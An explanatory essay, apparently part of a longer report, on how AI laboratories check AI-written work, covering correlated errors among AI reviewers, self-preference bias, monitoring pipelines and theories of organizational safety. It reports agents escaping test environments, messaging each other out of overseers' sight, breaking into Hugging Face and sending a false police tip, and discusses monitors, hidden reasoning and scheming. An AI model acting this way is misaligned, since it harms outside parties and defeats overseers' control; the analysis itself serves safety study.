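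Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company. Each model picked the better of two responses 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the formula above, a second such judge would catch only about 40 percent of the first one's errors.

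Wrong labels in the test could explain part of this, because good judges will all be marked wrong on a mislabeled question. If 2 percent of the labels were wrong and the judges otherwise made independent errors 6 percent of the time, their errors would appear correlated at about 0.2. Roughly one label in twenty would have to be wrong to produce the whole 0.56. Knight and Leveson's suggestion about testing may explain much of the rest. As models improve, they stop making the mistakes that other models don't make, and the remaining mistakes are on questions that are hard for all of them.

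### Too kind to their own work

AI reviewers often judge work produced by the same model they run on. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions, then ranked one another's answers along with their own. All eight favored their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

Errors in what a model has learned are enough to explain this. A model that has learned something false about a drug will write it in its answer and then find nothing wrong when it reviews that answer. Kim and colleagues found the same effect between models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model scored a small Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model.

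This also explains why hiding the author's name, which can curb favoritism among human reviewers, would not solve the problem. In the medical study, telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias.

The size of the bias varies a lot. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to children, found no strong tendency for judges to favor their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favored their own families by about three or four percentage points, and a third was nearly three points harsher on its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists* (2026) warns that a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. That can't easily explain the medical result, because that study compared each model's ranking of an answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer.

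### Would a different model help?

The usual advice is to have a model from another company do the review. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the first model's program and could rewrite it but not run it. The table gives the share of final programs that worked.

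| Who wrote the program | No review | Claude reviewed it | GPT reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's reviews improved GPT's programs slightly more than GPT's own reviews did. But GPT made Claude's programs worse, repairing three and breaking thirteen. The best results came when Claude wrote the program, whether or not it also reviewed it. On this evidence, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model from the writer, and a weaker reviewer that could change the programs did harm.

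In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. This is not clear evidence that diversity helped, because a single review by GPT-5.4 also found 64, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many as the mixed pair. Claude's score may also be too low, because most of its reviews in that comparison were in English and the scoring program searched for Korean keywords.

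Still, the two models found partly different errors. Together they found 85, but they would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent. The result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses, so a second company's model was some help but far from an independent check.

A model's maker is a poor guide to how much it differs from other models. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three models from Google. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small models that anyone can download. A small model was wrong about a third of the time, but my formula implies that it would still be a surprisingly good second judge.

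Two leading models used as judges would both be wrong on nearly 5 percent of questions, while a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on less than 4 percent. But the small model would wrongly dispute about 30 percent of the answers, compared with about 3 percent for a second leading model, and somebody would have to settle those disputes.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to choose reviewers by measuring how much they differ. Tieman and Markou collected ordinary writing from 38 models and used a file-compression program to measure how much each pair's writing had in common. Pairs with the least in common shared about half as many excess failures on ten unrelated tests as pairs with the most. Differences in what the texts meant did not predict shared failures. The link between the compression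 measure and shared failures is fairly weak, and nobody has yet shown that a panel chosen this way catches more errors.

### Fresh eyes and different information

An easier remedy is to start the same model in a new session, where it can't see the conversation that produced the work. This resembles asking a nurse to calculate a dose without telling her the first answer. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) found that a review in a fresh session did better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review in the original session. The later experiment may explain this result, because changing the session made little difference to which errors Claude found, while changing the model made more. A fresh session can stop a model from defending what it has just written, but it doesn't give the model any new knowledge.

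Changing the instructions does even less. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' responses more random, but the nine judges were still worth only about 2.2 independent ones. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure slightly, to 1.9. Song withheld the original request from reviewers, so they had to judge the work on its own. The weaker reviewers' scores rose by two or three points and the strongest one's did not change, but Song did not test whether these differences were more than chance.

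A reviewer should help more when it has new information. A reviewer that can run a program sees what the program does, which neither its author nor another reader could know for certain from the code alone. The reviewers in Xiang and colleagues' experiment could not run programs, and GPT might have broken fewer of Claude's programs if it had been able to test its changes first.

### Tests and proofs

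A test does not depend on a reviewer's opinion, but it catches only the faults it happens to trigger. The shared geometry mistake in Ron and colleagues' experiment affected roughly 420 inputs in a million. A set of 200 random tests had only about an 8 percent chance of including one of them, which is why so many faulty programs passed. With 10,000 tests, the chance would have been over 98 percent. Adding tests is therefore a much better use of resources here than adding reviewers, as long as someone knows the right answers. Ron and colleagues had a carefully checked reference program to supply them. If a model writes both the program and its tests, it may make the same geometry mistake in both.

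A formal proof covers every input. A proof checker applies fixed logical rules to each step, so it rejects a wrong argument however persuasive it is. But the proof shows only that the program does what its formal specification requires. If the specification describes the wrong circle, a program that computes that circle will pass. The Mars Polar Lander's software also did what its specification required. With a proof, the specification needs independent judgment instead of the program, and it is usually shorter and easier for a person to read.

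Testing alone cannot establish very high reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently at the level of reliability life-critical systems need. Joint failures at that level, like airline crashes, would be too rare to count in a trial.

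### Are people any more independent?

AI reviewers have advantages over the human checkers described in the last section. They do not get tired or bored after a thousand correct answers. A company can also easily have each one judge separately, without telling it that the others exist, which removes the most obvious reason for shirking.

A company can also measure how much its AI reviewers' misses overlap, which is nearly impossible with nurses. Suppose it plants 1,000 errors and each of two reviewers misses 100. If about 10 of those misses are the same, the reviewers are close to independent. If 55 are the same, the correlation is 0.5, and the company should spend its money on something other than a third copy. The result depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, which may be harder to spot. In Song's experiment, Claude planted the errors that it later looked for.

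People also share training and blind spots. Knight and Leveson's most experienced programmer, who had worked at two major laboratories, made several of the same mistakes as the others. The students' programs failed together ten times as often as independence predicts, against about four times for the AI agents' programs, so by this measure the students were more alike. But the measure counts the inputs on which at least two programs failed, regardless of how many failed on each. At most eight of the students' 27 programs failed on the same input, and that happened on only two inputs. The agents' programs had 121 matching pairs, about as many as one group of 16 programs with the same fault would produce.

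Kohli's comparison favors people more clearly. Ten human judges were equivalent to between four and six independent ones, depending on the task, while nine models were equivalent to a little over two. The human estimate treats the judges as interchangeable, and it comes from questions where a human majority determined the right answer, which gives people an advantage.

A human reviewer can be worth having even if she is much less accurate than the AI. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10 percent of errors, and a second copy's misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. Then 5.5 percent of errors get past both. If the second reviewer is instead a person who misses 30 percent, but independently of the AI, only 3 percent get past both. She remains the better second check until the correlation between her misses and the AI's reaches about 0.18. The correlation could easily exceed that if she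 saw the AI's approval before reading the work herself, as the radiologists did.

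## How do AI laboratories check work now done largely by AI?

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing cited in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026). The filing also put the code contributed per engineer each day at over 45 times the 2024 level. If a colleague needed ten minutes a day to read one engineer's code in 2024, reading 45 times as much with the same care would take seven and a half hours. A laboratory in this position needs far more human reviewers or has to rely on machines to check much of its code.

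### How much of the work AI does

The change was fast. *The 80% Threshold* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's June report, puts Claude's share of the code merged in May at over 80 percent. Engineers were then merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Some of the jump from eight to 45 comes from the different baselines. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, since a model can write a long program where a short one would do, but somebody or something still has to check the long program.

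Writing code is also a smaller part of research than it may seem, because someone has to decide what to build and what the results mean. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be too generous to Claude. Such a bias would affect the trend less, unless the models became more generous between February and August.

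OpenAI researchers describe the same pressure in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), writing that the volume of AI-written code "quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight". Most software developers rely on AI less than Anthropic does. In a 2026 survey by BairesDev, a software outsourcing company, 42 percent of developers used AI to write at least half their code, up from 12 percent a year earlier.

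A laboratory where AI does most of the coding may still employ many people. In September 2025, Anthropic announced plans to triple its workforce outside the United States. But total headcount is a poor measure of checking, because most employees of an AI company don't review code or watch training runs. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026, which strengthened security without increasing headcount. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many people check AI's work, so outsiders can't tell whether that number is rising or falling.

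### Who reviews the code

Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before the company merges it into the main program. By March 2026, code per engineer at Anthropic had tripled in a year. That month, the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* called review a bottleneck and said that reviewers skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them carefully. Anthropic was already using teams of AI agents to review nearly all of its own pull requests, and it began selling a similar service.

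According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Claude now handles style, fixes bugs and adds tests, while human experts review legal risks, security-sensitive code and trust boundaries (the points where a program accepts data or commands from outside). Anthropic expects to change this division of work as its models improve. Dividing the work this way saves experts' time for the most dangerous changes, as Zhao and colleagues recommended for hospitals, but it works only if someone recognizes which changes are dangerous.

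The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has published an account of its code reviews. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90 percent of the tool's code and that nobody on the team keeps the whole program in mind. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. An AI reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

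Fifty rounds of review may well catch more faults than one, because the code changes between rounds and each revision can introduce new faults. But the rounds are not independent checks if similar models do all the reading. It is harder to assess what the team loses when its engineers lack a mental model of the code. Engineers on large programs have long understood only their own part, so the team may not have lost much, but each part used to have an author who could explain it. An engineer who has never worked through a piece of code is less able to notice that Claude has misunderstood it.

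Anthropic more cautiously advises its customers to combine AI review with a rule that the person responsible for a piece of code must approve any change to it.

Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code* (2026) reports that an AI security review checks every engineer's pull request at OpenAI and can block the change without a human decision. The reviewing models outperform people on benchmarks of correctness and security. Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead, argues that people should therefore spend less time reading code and more time discussing plans before anyone writes it.

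A machine with a veto can't by itself let through a change that a person would have stopped, but people may read less carefully because they expect the machine to catch everything. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's system, Trębacz warned of this over-reliance and also that models might learn to game the checks. About 80 percent of engineers' reactions to the AI's comments were positive, which is good evidence that the comments are useful but doesn't show how many problems the AI missed.

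Neither laboratory appears to have published the share of serious faults that its reviewers miss. Either could estimate it with planted faults.

### What other software teams do

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey that gives a wider view of the same problem. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, few of whom are likely to work at AI laboratories.

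| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Developers still manually review most or all AI-written code | 82% |
| A person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags | 74% |
| Understand the intent of AI-written changes, but not every detail | 58% |
| AI agents review the code that they wrote | 47% |
| Very confident of understanding AI-written code as well as human-written code | 26% |
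| The organization tracks defects that reach users | 22% |
| The organization has clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code | 14% |

CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review. It benefits from the finding that 45 percent of respondents consider review capacity their biggest bottleneck, and from making it look unwise to let a coding agent review its own code. The answers are also opinions, and nobody checked how carefully the 82 percent read.

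Two-thirds of survey respondents said that pull requests had grown, and CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, thinks people skim them because nobody has time to read every line. Many organizations therefore have a formal human check that is weaker in practice. Verifying the problems that the AI flags doesn't make up for this, because it removes false alarms but doesn't catch the faults that the AI missed.

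The survey also asked who is accountable when one AI writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Nearly half chose the person who requested the change, and only 14 percent chose the person who approved it. This is discouraging in light of Cymek's experiments on individual feedback, because approvers who are not held responsible have little reason to read closely.

CodeRabbit uses something closer to Cymek's remedy with its own engineers. It releases most low-risk changes without human review but tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review must have their changes reviewed until their record improves. This requires knowing which defects got through, and fewer than a quarter of the organizations in the survey track them.

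### Decisions that still need a person

Laboratories keep people in charge of a few large decisions. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a powerful model needs. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

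Under these rules, the advisory group can object but has no veto, so it resembles the engineers at Morton Thiokol more than the sailors on a carrier's deck. The process has still stopped at least one model. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that OpenAI gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests.

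OpenAI also wants written arguments for safety. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgment might no longer hold. Recording those conditions is unusual and useful, because later staff can then know what to watch for. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks.) According to the paper, such arguments can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

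The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by more than one person among its protections on access to unreleased models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This applies the nuclear forces' two-person rule to software. It guards against a dishonest or careless employee, and it adds little work because such requests should be much rarer than pull requests.

### What noticed the incidents of 2026

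In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models when they got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes in detail how the company found out.

An OpenAI team saw part of the problem in late May, when agents in training were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4 the agents overloaded an internal service, causing an outage. Security staff opened an incident the next day and repaired the service, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, and the tests resumed. On July 19 a security alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials, and the next day investigators connected it to Hugging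 Face, which had already announced an intrusion on July 16.

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. An extra observer in May would probably have made little difference, since people had already seen the agents misbehave. They either did not realize how serious it was or did not get the information to those who later needed it. The company had a second chance during the outage, but people treated it as the ordinary technical fault it appeared to be.

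OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had not applied them to every run in which models used tools, so they could not catch problems in the runs left out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated the monitors on the work it considered most risky.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that OpenAI's disclosure of an accident prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The search found three cases in which Claude had entered real organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic's own checks had not caught them at the time.

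The search was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that AI agents chose about 141,000 transcripts to scan but missed a set that should have been included. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a single configuration error had connected several of the tests to the real internet.

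Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

This result is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A search that catches only half of all serious cases would find all four one time in sixteen. The four cases were also known in advance, so the people designing the search knew what to look for. And Claude could not have caught anything in the 98 percent of transcripts that the first pass had set aside.

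In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some involving websites of American government agencies. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that in one of these cases, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

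None of these discoveries came from a person reading a transcript as the model worked, which is unsurprising given the volume. Reading all 481 million transcripts at one minute each would take about 4,000 people working full time for a year.

### An hour to decide

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Meanwhile, it extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a stronger model, the monitoring covers all tool use.

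The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly every word). They pass anything suspicious to more capable and expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

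The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. A team that is unsure, or too busy to find out, has to stop. On the night before the Challenger launch, the burden fell on those who wanted to delay. Stopping a training run for a false alarm also costs little compared with postponing a shuttle launch, though research managers under pressure may see it differently after repeated false alarms in a week.

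OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes four automated layers followed by a human response, so AI does all the routine monitoring and people see only what it passes on. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* added a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI部署AI"控制室"* (2026) that monitors can also pause some jobs without waiting for a person.

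Where people make the decision, their part takes about half of the hour between the first sign of trouble and the halt. In July the agents took about a day to go from finding Hugging Face credentials to running code on its servers, so a halt within an hour would have been soon enough, but it might be too late in a faster attack. Fortune describes a similar system at Anthropic that blocks a suspicious action and ends the task before alerting a human.

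Control Room also stops all the models it covers if it fails. That would interrupt everybody's research, so the failure could hardly stay hidden for long, unlike the closed valves at Three Mile Island.

This arrangement depends on the monitors detecting trouble. They rely partly on models' written reasoning, and Fortune points out that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

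OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits ordinary traffic, and has people try to fool the monitors. In an earlier test, OpenAI replayed a small number of sessions in which a model had misbehaved. New safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and staff judged all the misses to be minor. But a replay can include only misbehavior that someone has already found. The audits are more informative about undiscovered misbehavior, provided the auditors don't overlook the same things as the monitors.

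The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. This is expensive at OpenAI's scale, though far less so than running every job twice. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say how much of its total computing it monitors. The August rule also leaves out weaker models, and the model that wrote to the Philadelphia police was one of Anthropic's smallest.

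OpenAI had to stop again on September 20, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days because a research model had gained limited internet access. It now runs frontier training without a live internet connection. As Leveson recommended, this removes a hazard instead of adding another watcher.

OpenAI pages three teams to answer alerts, but neither laboratory appears to have published how many people are on duty at night, how many alerts each person handles, or how often they pause a run that turns out to be harmless. Workload matters because thirty minutes may be plenty for a rested engineer with one alert but is very little for someone with six.

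### Outsiders with a desk

Both laboratories have recently let outside assessors work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

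OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organizations: METR, the safety laboratory Apollo Research, and Transluce and Goodfire, which study the inner workings of AI models. Each works on an agreed topic in a secure room at OpenAI and can talk to employees. The rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

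Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these assessors work at the companies' invitation. A company could decline to renew an arrangement that embarrassed it, or agree only to topics on which it expected to do well. The four organizations at OpenAI also provide less redundancy than they appear to if each examines something different, because none would be checking another's work.

Outside reviewers may still be the most independent people at a laboratory, since their pay and promotion don't depend on the next model coming out on time. They could also find out some of what the laboratories don't publish, such as how many planted faults get past the AI reviewers. Anthropic has already benefited from outside review, because its staff found the January incident while preparing the files for METR to read.

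## What do the rival theories predict for a laboratory staffed mostly by AI?

An outside assessor could plant a hundred flaws in a laboratory's work and count how many got past its reviewers. Landau, the Berkeley group, Perrow and Sagan would have disagreed about whether adding another reviewer would lower that number. None of their theories was about AI laboratories, so anyone applying them has to infer predictions from their premises. Some researchers who write about AI have reached similar conclusions.

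Suppose a laboratory once had 100 researchers and now has 20. AI agents do the rest of the research and most of the checking.

### Copies that seldom disagree

Landau thought an organization could detect an error only if two of its sources could disagree. The 80 researchers who left would have disagreed fairly often. One might have found a result odd, and another might have analyzed the same data differently out of habit. If copies of one model replace them, fewer disagreements will reach the remaining staff, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. The staff may then think the work has improved. Landau's premises imply that undetected errors will increase as people leave, unless the AI reviewers make their mistakes independently.

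His premises also imply that AI could give a laboratory more useful redundancy than laboratories have had before. The usual objection to duplication was its cost. Few laboratories would pay a second team of people to repeat every important experiment from scratch, but agents running on a different model could repeat it cheaply without seeing the first result.

Researchers have directly stated the condition about separate failures. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, recommended building AI systems from several different models in case one contained a critical error. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied the same condition to safeguards against dangerous AI.

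Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and tentatively concluded that many would fail under the same conditions. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can't show how often this would happen. They would often prefer to study a technique that fails more often than the others if it fails in different circumstances. They would also keep some methods in reserve.

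In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to research by AI agents. They imagine agents writing ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If all ten papers rest on the same theory of how models behave, together they may provide little more evidence than one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher initially gives even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper, if sound, divides those odds by three. Ten independent papers would lower the probability to about one in 59,000. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, the results would have looked reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The probability of scheming is then about one in eleven.

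### Slack to keep or to cut

The Berkeley researchers attributed safety to slack, to people who had practiced taking over each other's work, and to real authority to stop. AI labor could free up time for the slack and the practice. If agents do four-fifths of the research, a laboratory of 100 people could keep everyone and have them spend most of their time reading logs, rehearsing emergencies and learning each other's systems. It could also keep only 20 and save the other salaries. Either way, it would get the same research done on an ordinary day. The larger staff would make a difference only when something went wrong, much as the spare capacity in BART's tunnel looked wasteful until the earthquake. HRO research therefore suggests that safety depends less on how much work AI does than on how managers use the time it saves.

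*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect managers to cut redundancy. The title borrows Diane Vaughan's term for gradually coming to treat known flaws as normal. The paper compares AI laboratories with NASA before Challenger, the nuclear industry before Three Mile Island, and Boeing before two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had let software push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor, and its own employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee. AI laboratories likewise write, run and enforce many of their own safety tests. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that three disasters can show how such drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

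They want safety staff to report outside the chain of managers under pressure to release models, and to be able to stop a release without those managers overruling them. A sailor on a carrier's deck has similar authority. But a reviewer with a veto must also be able to tell when to use it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) therefore recommends a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, access to the original evidence, and protection for reviewers who exercise independent judgment.

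A laboratory can't tell from its AI's accuracy alone how many people this would take. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. Perhaps one system was better at signaling which of its answers were doubtful.

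HRO research also implies that the remaining 20 people will get worse at taking over from the AI unless they keep practicing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly warns that overseers may gradually lose the skills and knowledge they need. A laboratory could test this with drills in which the staff have to trace a fault without AI, much like the drills in which some of a carrier's crew pretend to be casualties.

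### Research that no longer waits

Perrow classed research firms as loosely coupled because researchers can usually leave a puzzling result for a few days. With AI agents, one agent's result can become another's starting point within minutes, before anybody has looked at it. Perrow's premises therefore imply that automation moves a laboratory toward the part of his chart where he expected normal accidents. This is an inference, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which draws on Perrow, cautions that anyone applying his theory to an AI system has to explain which interactions matter.

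Projects in a laboratory would often be connected through shared code. Suppose they all use the same scoring program, and a bug that makes evasive models look honest goes unnoticed for three days. A human team that runs four experiments a day would have 12 bad results. Agents that run 400 a day would have 1,200, and would have chosen many of the later experiments because of earlier false results. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to get worse when agents start inventing their own measures of success, because a hidden flaw in a measure affects all the research that relies on it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adds that bad behavior can spread faster among agents that are very similar and closely connected.

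Speed also helps with repairs. Once somebody finds the bug, the agents can repeat their 1,200 experiments in three days, the same time the people would need to repeat their 12. The damage is much harder to undo if the bad results have already led the laboratory to release a model.

Some systems do irreversible harm before anyone can react. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses this case to show that a software change can do severe harm even when no skill at deception is involved. The case is also a good example of tight coupling, though the fault was fairly simple.

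That review of Google DeepMind's safety argument took six people three months, each working about a day a week. AI could change a lot in that time. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power available to AI laboratories doubles every seven months, while better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. At these rates, a laboratory's effective computing power would double about every 3.7 months and grow by about three-quarters during a three-month review.

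Lermen expects automated research to speed this up, because better AI would then do better AI research. In his simplest model, the rate of improvement is proportional to the AI's current ability, so progress is exponential. The model assumes that research isn't held back by anything else, such as slow experiments or a shortage of chips. Such bottlenecks frustrate researchers, but in Perrow's theory they provide slack.

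A laboratory could also add slack on purpose, by making agents wait before they build on a result or by keeping projects from sharing code. Many organizations already stop their agents often; *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Perrow's theory gives less reason to add AI reviewers than to add slack, since a reviewer that can edit the work is one more part that can interact with the others.

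### Inattentive people and a faster pace

Sagan worried that each extra guard might be a traitor. Adding copies of one AI model hardly raises that risk, because if one copy is scheming, probably all of them are. But for the same reason, Bunn's reassurance that loyal guards would outnumber a traitor doesn't apply to the copies. The laboratory would be better off if the model misbehaved only in certain situations, since copies doing other work might then report it.

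Sagan's argument about shirking applies mainly to the 20 people, and several writers on AI have made the same prediction. Lermen expects people to double-check less after everything turns out to be correct in the first few rounds, and thinks false alarms also make people complacent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, repeated requests for approval can lead reviewers to approve by reflex long before a failure gets through and exposes the habit.

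Even an alert staff could read very little of what the agents wrote. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people could read if they did nothing else at work. The ratio probably exaggerates the problem, because much of the text would be working notes, and nobody reads all of a human colleague's notes. But if people read only summaries, they would depend on the AI that writes them.

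The 20 people might still be more careful than the 100 were. This is an inference from Ting's model and Cymek's experiments. If one named person is responsible for each project, she can't assume that somebody else has read it. People disagree about whether a larger staff would be better anyway. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* says that its author and people at AI laboratories disagree about whether a company can hire many people without becoming hard to steer.

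Holding someone accountable does little good if she has more to check than she can read. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that human overseers can create an illusion of control and become scapegoats when something goes wrong. After an overseer is scapegoated, her colleagues may hide mistakes to protect themselves, which is one reason Sagan gave for why organizations fail to learn.

Sagan's overcompensation would show up as a faster pace or riskier work. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a system in which redundant AI agents vote on each step, and argues that this would allow AI to be used in fields where it had been too unreliable, such as medical diagnosis and industrial control. This is a benefit if the votes are as reliable as the proposal assumes, but if the agents share more mistakes than expected, people will have used AI in dangerous work too early because of the safeguard.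 *The Six Sigma Agent* also warns that high reliability may lead people to rely on the system too much.

It also says that the design embodies the five habits of high-reliability organizations, and treats a consensus of agents as deference to expertise. Weick and Sutcliffe meant something different by the term. On a carrier, it may mean letting one sailor who knows the equipment overrule everyone else, even though that sailor would lose a vote.

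### Three AI reviewers and one person

Suppose three copies of a model review every piece of work, and all three miss the same 5 percent of flaws. A person then reads the work, and her misses are independent of theirs. If she misses 20 percent of flaws, 1 percent get past everyone. If she has become complacent and misses 60 percent, 3 percent get past everyone. Two attentive people working independently without AI, who each miss 20 percent, would together miss 4 percent.

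| Reviewers | Flaws missed | Missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 5% | 50 |
| Two attentive people, no AI | 4% | 40 |
| Three copies and a complacent person | 3% | 30 |
| Three copies and an attentive person | 1% | 10 |

These figures are invented, but the harm they attribute to complacency is plausible. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the British breast-screening readers missed about twice as large a share when they used it as when they worked without it.

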